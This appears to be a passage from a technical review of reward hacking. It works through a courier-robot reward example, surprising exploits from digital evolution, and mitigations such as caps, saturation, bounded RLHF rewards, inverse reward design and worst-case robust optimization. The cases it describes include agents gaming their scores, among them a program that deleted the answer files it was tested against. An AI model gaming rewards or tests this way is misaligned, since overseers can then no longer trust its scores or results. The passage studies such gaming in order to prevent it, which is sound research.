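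However, understanding a reward has at least two parts. In *Transparent Value Alignment*, Sanneman (2023) measured in several ways how closely people's idea of a reward matched an agent's, then analyzed which measures varied together. The measures fell into two groups, one reflecting whether a person had the same features and weights in mind as the agent, and the other whether the person expected the same policy. These correspond roughly to the location and behavior steps. For example, someone can know that the courier's weights are 3 and 2 and still expect it to drive at (2, 2).

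*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* also found that information about rewards had limited value by itself. In its experiment, 124 people tried to understand an agent playing a simple strategy game. Some saw bars that broke down the rewards the agent expected from its choices, some saw maps of what it was paying attention to, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

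None of these participants had to find an exploit. Ordinary behavior is probably easier to predict, because the reader can assume the agent will act sensibly. To foresee an exploit, the reader has to imagine a strange policy that nobody intended and work out that it would score well.

### Researchers surprised by their own scores

The best-known evidence that people can't do this comes from evolutionary computing, where a program copies and varies the candidates that do best on a score called a fitness function. For this purpose, a fitness function is a reward. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results. Some came from faults in the score and others from faults elsewhere:

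| What the score measured | What evolved | Where the fault was |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest height of a creature's center of gravity | A tall tower that never moved | Score |
| Average speed over the ground | A tall, rigid body that fell over | Score |
| Stress on a landing aircraft | A braking force so large that the computer recorded it as zero | Simulator |
| Difference between a program's output and the files of correct answers | A program that deleted those files | Testing program |

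Someone reading the first two scores could have asked whether a tall creature would do well without walking or jumping. Someone reading only the other two scores could not have predicted their exploits, because the aircraft exploit depended on how the computer stored large numbers, and the file-deleting exploit depended on what the testing program did when the files were missing.

Lehman and colleagues also cite a result from computer science that nobody can predict what many programs will do without running them. This result applies to programs in general and doesn't make every reward unpredictable. Anyone can work out the courier's best setting by hand, for example. For a complicated simulator, though, working out the consequences may take as much effort as running it.

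### Does hindsight make exploits look obvious?

The motionless tower seems easy to foresee once someone has described it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Lehman and colleagues warn readers about this bias and ask them to accept that the experimenters were surprised.

The researcher Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped, but an earlier score based on height had let a tower win by standing still. He changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Evolution then produced a heavy head on top of a long pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and somersaulted. The foot was the lowest block at the start, so swinging it into the air earned a high score without a jump. Krcah didn't foresee this exploit, even though he had just seen another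 one based on height and was trying to prevent it.

When physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point, which their energy model had failed to rule out. They corrected the model, and the next search produced an arrangement that violated a different physical law.

But stories like these can't show how often exploits are foreseeable. The organizers asked for surprising anecdotes, received 90 submissions and chose a set of "greatest hits". A researcher who spots a loophole in a score and fixes it before running anything, or whose score works as intended, has no surprising story to submit. The collection shows that competent people miss exploits, including some they could have found in the formula, but not how many they catch.

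A designer's surprise at an exploit is also weak evidence that reading the reward could not have revealed it. The person who wrote a reward usually has the intended behavior in mind, while a reviewer can look for any way to earn a high score. Rajan's attacking models searched this way and found exploits in tests that other people had written.

A fair test would collect written predictions before training, from readers who don't know the outcome, and would include both rewards that worked and rewards that failed. It would also count false alarms. Suppose a reviewer lists 20 possible exploits for each of ten rewards, and training produces eight exploits, six of which are on the lists. People would later remember that the reviewer foresaw three quarters of the exploits, even though 194 of the 200 predictions did not come true. A designer who read the lists before training would not have known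 which six to fix first.

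## Whether caps, saturation and penalties prevent extremes

A designer who can't foresee every exploit can still try to discourage extreme behavior. Early stopping and quantilizers do this by limiting how hard the agent searches for reward. Caps, saturation and penalties change the reward itself, so that beyond some point more of a feature adds no reward, adds little or reduces it. They suit readable rewards because a designer can apply them to one named feature at a time.

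With a reward of 2v + c, the courier robot goes to (3, 1), although its owner wants (2, 2). Most of these devices can move it to (2, 2) if the designer picks the right numbers. They differ in how the robot behaves when the numbers are slightly wrong.

### A cap on speed

The owner could stop paying for speed above 2:

reward = 2 · min(v, 2) + c

Up to a speed of 2, each unit of speed adds 2 points and takes away a unit of clearance worth 1 point. Beyond 2, more speed adds no points but still takes away clearance. The owner's setting, (2, 2), therefore scores 6, while (3, 1) and (1, 3) each score 5.

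The cap makes the weight on speed much less important. Any weight above 1 sends the robot to (2, 2), so a designer who doubles the weight by mistake does no harm. The position of the cap matters instead. A cap at 2.7 sends the robot to (2.7, 1.3), and nothing in the formula shows that this is too fast. The cap works here only because the designer already knew that the right speed was 2. The right speed may be easier to judge than a ratio of weights, for example if the building has a speed limit.

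### Square roots and logarithms

Saturation gradually reduces the value of each additional unit. Under √v + √c, the first unit of speed adds 1 point, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. The owner's setting, (2, 2), scores 2.83 and the two corners score 2.73, so the robot chooses (2, 2) even though the formula doesn't include a target of 2.

This success depends on the equal weights. If a is the weight on speed and b the weight on clearance, the robot does best when c/v = (b/a)². With weights of 2 and 1, it would like a speed of 3.2 and stops at the maximum of 3. Logarithms bend more sharply than square roots, and with them the best ratio is c/v = b/a:

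| Weights on speed and clearance | No saturation | Square roots | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | Anything from (1, 3) to (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| 1.1 and 1 | (3, 1) | (2.19, 1.81) | (2.10, 1.90) |
| 3 and 2 | (3, 1) | (2.77, 1.23) | (2.40, 1.60) |
| 2 and 1 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) | (2.67, 1.33) |

Saturation replaces the sudden jump between corners with a gradual change, so someone tuning the weights can see which way to adjust them. The weights can still be wrong, and the designer also has to choose the saturation curve.

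### Penalties and limits

Subtracting a penalty of p points per unit of speed from 2v + c leaves (2 − p)v + c, which is another weighted sum. The robot therefore still jumps between corners, moving from (3, 1) to (1, 3) when p passes 1.

A quadratic penalty can hold the robot at (2, 2), because it grows faster as speed rises:

reward = 2v + c − 0.25v²

Along the limit v + c = 4, each extra unit of speed gains 1 point after the loss of clearance, while the penalty grows at a rate of 0.5v points per unit, so the two balance at v = 2. But the coefficient of 0.25 suits only this building. In a building where each unit of speed reduces clearance by 1.25 units, the same penalty slows the robot to 1.5, while the cap still holds it at 2.

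A hard constraint forbids speeds above 2 altogether. If the robot's control software enforces the limit, no amount of reward can buy a violation. Often a designer can't enforce a constraint this way, because it concerns something that only emerges over many steps, such as average clearance. A common approach is to charge the agent a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, for exceeding the limit:

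2v + c − λ(v − 2)

Training raises the penalty weight λ when the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it when the robot stays below. The correct λ equals the extra reward the robot could earn per unit increase in the limit. Here, raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 would raise the best score from 6 to 6.1, so λ should be 1.

The linear penalty makes the robot jump at exactly that point. At a penalty weight of 0.95, a robot that fully maximizes its reward goes to (3, 1) and breaks the limit. Training raises the weight to 1.05, the robot goes to (1, 3), and the weight falls again. The robot's average speed is 2, as the constraint requires, but it makes no delivery at that speed. An owner who cares about every delivery needs either a limit that the software enforces each time or a curved reward.

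### What happens to the parcels

None of these formulas includes a term for how carefully the robot handles parcels. Let g stand for care, from 0 (throwing) to 1 (gentle handling), and suppose that speed, clearance and care compete for the same resources, so v + c + g can be at most 5. The owner wants v = 2, c = 2 and g = 1.

| Reward | Speed and clearance | Care |
|---|---|---|
| 2v + c | (3, 2) | 0 |
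| 2v + c, with speed limited to 2 | (2, 3) | 0 |
| 2 · min(v, 2) + c | (2, 3) | 0 |
| 2v + c − 0.25v² | (2, 3) | 0 |
| √v + √c | (2.5, 2.5) | 0 |
| 2 · min(v, 2) + min(c, 2) | At least 2 each | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| −(v − 2)² − (c − 2)² | (2, 2) | Anything from 0 to 1 |

In the first five rows the robot gives up all care, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 predicts. If only speed is restrained, the robot can still put the parcels' share into clearance. Square roots shrink the gain from each step, but a full maximizer takes even the smallest gain.

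The last two rewards don't keep rising with their features, so the theorem no longer applies. The robot gains nothing by neglecting the parcels, but it has no reason to look after them either. If its control is imprecise, it has a slight reason to aim beyond the two caps, much as it kept a margin at the edge of a leaf, and this again leaves less care for the parcels. The reward in the last row removes this reason because overshooting lowers the reward as much as undershooting does. Even then, the robot would give the parcels less attention if that let it drive more steadily.

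Larger penalties don't solve the problem of unnamed features, as the SocioHack experiments showed.

### Rewards with a target

Living things keep some internal quantities near a target, which biologists call homeostasis. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) describes a 2011 model in which an animal acts to reduce its "drive", the mismatch between its current state and a stable one. The last reward in the table has this shape. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) argue that this shape suits needs that can be overfilled, and that diminishing returns suit goals with no natural limit, such as accumulating resources.

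One experiment tested whether two small language models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, respect rewards that penalize extremes when they read them. In each run, a model chose how much to consume at each of 100 steps and saw the full history of its actions and rewards. It gained a point for each unit consumed. If a quantity differed from its target by more than 10, the model lost 10 points for every unit of the difference.

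Both models largely succeeded when they had one quantity to control, but with two independent quantities, both sometimes pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about 40 steps, then let one climb until it was 227 units too high. In another run, it kept increasing its consumption by 5 units at a time. Near the end, it consumed 325 units in one step, which earned it 325 points, but it lost about 110,000 points for the overshoot.

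Diminishing returns didn't prevent extremes either. In one task, a model divided 10 units per step between two totals, and the reward grew with the logarithm of each total. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku soon began putting all 10 units into the same total at every step. It finished with totals of 1,076 and 154, so adding a unit to the smaller total would have earned about seven times as much reward as adding one to the larger. Telling the models that balancing the totals earned more reward improved the results but didn't eliminate the failures.

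The extreme behavior scored badly, so these models weren't exploiting their rewards. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, or falling back on habits from training that added up several goals linearly. They ran each model only 10 times on each task and sorted the failures by hand, so the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

A reward's shape affects an agent only if training or search optimizes that reward, and these models were only given theirs as text. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose training models on concave or homeostatic rewards, which would test the idea properly, but they haven't done so.

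### A ceiling on a learned score

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on bounded rewards. They bounded a single score from a neural network that had learned people's preferences. They measured success by how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's.

Without a bound, the score kept rising while the answers got worse. One model, asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, wrote at length about beaches and gave no comparison. Capping the score at a lower value and raising the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting policy from 0.01 to 0.1 each reduced the learned score and improved the answers.

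The shape of the bound mattered too. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that grows fast at first and then gradually saturates. Their preferred version is

reward = σ(score − score of the starting model's answer)

where σ is the same squashing function that Kalra and Brown used in their trees. It is steepest at 0, where training begins, and levels off toward 1. The table shows win rates against the starting model on a separate benchmark, adjusted for length, after one pass through the training data:

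| What training did with the score | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Used it unchanged | 0.1% |
| Clipped it to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled it using the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Applied the recommended curve | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits moved with the average score, so the ceiling could rise as the model found higher scores. During a second pass through the data, the rescaled version also declined, but the recommended curve did not.

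Another variant had a ceiling but the wrong shape. It grew slowly at first, then rose and leveled off abruptly:

reward = σ(3 · (score difference − 3))

With the slow-starting variant, early progress was slower and reward hacking returned later in training. This may be because nearly all of the variant's reward comes from raising the learned score where it is least reliable. Fu and colleagues found that the score became a poor guide to quality once the recommended curve passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a score difference of 1.39. Under the variant's formula, the reward at that difference is still less than 1% of its maximum.

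Part of the benefit came from steadier training. The study's main algorithm uses a second network, called a critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions erratic. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic. When GRPO trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the plain score, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52%. With the curve, it ended near 62%. GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group of answers, which can undo saturation. The curve turns score differences of 4, 5 and 6 into 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, but dividing by the spread widens the gaps between them again.

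With another model under GRPO, the plain score did slightly better than the curve, 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that the curve does little to raise a model's best performance. Its main advantage is that performance stays high for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training.

### From one score to several features

Not all of this carries over to a reward with named features. Applying an increasing concave function, such as a square root, to the total doesn't change how the options rank. The courier goes to (3, 1) under √(2v + c), just as it does under 2v + c. To change the courier's choice, the designer has to apply the function to each term before adding them up.

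Applying a saturating curve to a single score can still help in language model training, because training also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting policy. Suppose each extra point of score adds 0.1 to this penalty. With the plain score, each extra point always brings a net gain of 0.9, so training keeps favoring higher scores. With the recommended curve, the gain from a higher score falls below the added penalty at a difference of about 2.1. The courier has no such penalty unless its owner adds one.

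A ceiling on the total can remove useful distinctions between settings. Under min(2v + c, 6), the owner's setting scores 6, but so does (3, 0), which is full speed with no clearance.

The reason for a cap also differs between learned and hand-written rewards. A learned score becomes unreliable when it is very high, and developers can estimate where this starts by comparing the score with other judgments. A speed measurement may be as accurate at high speeds as at low ones, so the reason to cap a reward for speed has to come from the task, such as the risk of tipping over on corners. The advice to make a reward grow quickly at first carries over more easily, since a robot learns little from a reward that is almost flat around its initial behavior.

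### Treating the written reward as evidence

Caps, saturation and penalties all require the designer to know which feature needs restraining. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for features the designer never considered. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, but as good evidence only for the kind of environment the designer had in mind.

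"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a robot that drives to a target over dirt and grass. The designer rewards short routes and penalizes driving on grass. No test map contains lava, so the reward doesn't penalize it. A robot that optimizes the reward as written will drive through lava on a new map.

The method has three steps:

1. Work out how a robot following the written weights would behave in the design environment.
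2. Consider many possible true weights. Treat each set as more likely if this behavior would earn a high true reward compared with the alternatives.
3. Plan a route in the new environment using a range of likely weights.

The design environment has no lava, so the weight on lava has no effect in steps 1 and 2. The evidence fits a large penalty, a large bonus or a weight of zero equally well. The robot therefore remains uncertain whether the designer wants it to avoid lava.

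This knowledge helps only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step costs 1 point. The direct route takes 4 steps, 2 of them on lava, and the detour takes 8:

| Points per lava step | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −24 | −8 |

By the average, the robot still drives through the lava. By the worst case, it takes the detour.

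In simulated maps with 5% lava, robots that combined this inference with worst-case planning entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and had only 50 raw readings for each square. It did worse when software first sorted each square into a known terrain type, because the software could misclassify lava as the target.

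Another experiment gave the robot two sensors whose readings matched on every design map but differed on lava, which one sensor misclassified as the target. The written reward used only one of the sensors, but a reward using the other would have produced the same behavior on the design maps. The cautious robot therefore went to a target that both sensors detected.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot's caution would also make it avoid good surprises, such as an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they suggest that it should ask the designer instead. The candidate reward functions must also include one close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, a weighted sum of those colors would probably not match what the designer wants.

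The method also assumes that the written reward leads to good behavior in the design environment, so it helps with lava, which is new, but not with an exploit that was there from the start. If throwing parcels already earns a high reward in the building used to design the reward, the method treats throwing as evidence of what the owner wants. The way He and Dragan choose test roads partly addresses this, because the designer sees the resulting behavior and can revise the weights.

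### Planning for the worst weights

Worst-case planning can also help when the features are familiar and only their weights are uncertain. Suppose the courier's owner is sure that the true reward lies somewhere between 2v + c and v + 2c, with weights that add up to 3. The corners (3, 1) and (1, 3) each score between 5 and 7, depending on the weights. The setting (2, 2) always scores 6, so it has the best worst case. Averaging the two formulas would leave all three settings tied, as the owner's coin toss did. If the true reward is 2v + c, the robot scores one point less by choosing (2, 2) than it would with (3, 1).

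The result depends on how the owner describes the uncertainty. If the owner fixes the weight on clearance at 1 and lets the weight on speed range from 0.5 to 2, the worst case is always a speed weight of 0.5, and the robot goes to (1, 3). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a similar problem, because the route with the best worst case changed with the reference point for measuring rewards.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* applies the idea to trained agents. It looks for the policy π that solves

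max over π of min over R of J(π, R)

where J is the expected return and R ranges over all rewards that the designer considers possible. Each candidate must have a chosen correlation r with the proxy on the behavior of a trusted reference policy. The researchers scale the candidates so that the reference policy averages 0 under all of them. In a linear version, every candidate is also a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. Lagrange multipliers enforce these conditions while the program finds the worst weights for the current policy, and training then improves the policy against those weights.

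The researchers compared both versions with an earlier method by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, which penalizes a policy for departing from the reference policy. The table uses the same scale as the candidates, on which the reference policy scores 0:

| Task and method | True reward | Worst case, proxy's features | Worst case, true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, earlier method | 16.91 | −0.69 | −0.83 |
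| Traffic, all correlated rewards | 12.70 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Traffic, linear rewards only | 16.46 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| Pandemic, earlier method | −1.04 | −2.41 | −2.65 |
| Pandemic, all correlated rewards | 1.25 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| Pandemic, linear rewards only | 3.65 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

In the traffic task, guarding against every correlated reward earned a quarter less true reward than the earlier method. Guarding only against weighted sums of the features reduced the true reward very little, because the agent no longer had to prepare for strange rewards that nobody would write. In the pandemic task, this linear version also did best on the true reward. Readable features help here because knowing what the terms are narrows down what could go wrong.

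A designer can also read the worst-case weights to see which term makes a policy most vulnerable. For the traffic policy that guarded against all correlated rewards, nearly all the weight was on headway, the gap between cars.

The general version was less successful by its own standard, the worst-case score over all correlated rewards. It scored −268 in traffic and −63 in the pandemic task. Keeping the reference policy unchanged would have scored 0 in both, so training evidently did not find the policy with the best worst-case score.

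The general version's results also depended heavily on the value chosen for the correlation r, whose true value a designer usually doesn't know. Choosing a lower r means preparing for a wider range of rewards. On the traffic task's original scale, the reference policy had a true reward of −1,004. The general version improved this to −750 with r at 0.3, but fell to −1,428 at 0.1 and −1,337 at 0.9. The researchers suggest starting from a moderate value, or estimating r from a sample of situations where someone can supply the true reward.

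The linear version needs a good list of features. The researchers didn't run it on an insulin-dosing task, because choosing among the many health measurements would have required medical knowledge. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out political cost, which the true reward included. The linear policy was guaranteed to beat the reference policy under weighted sums of the proxy's own features. When the researchers added political cost to the list, that guarantee disappeared, and the worst-case weights fell mostly on the added feature.
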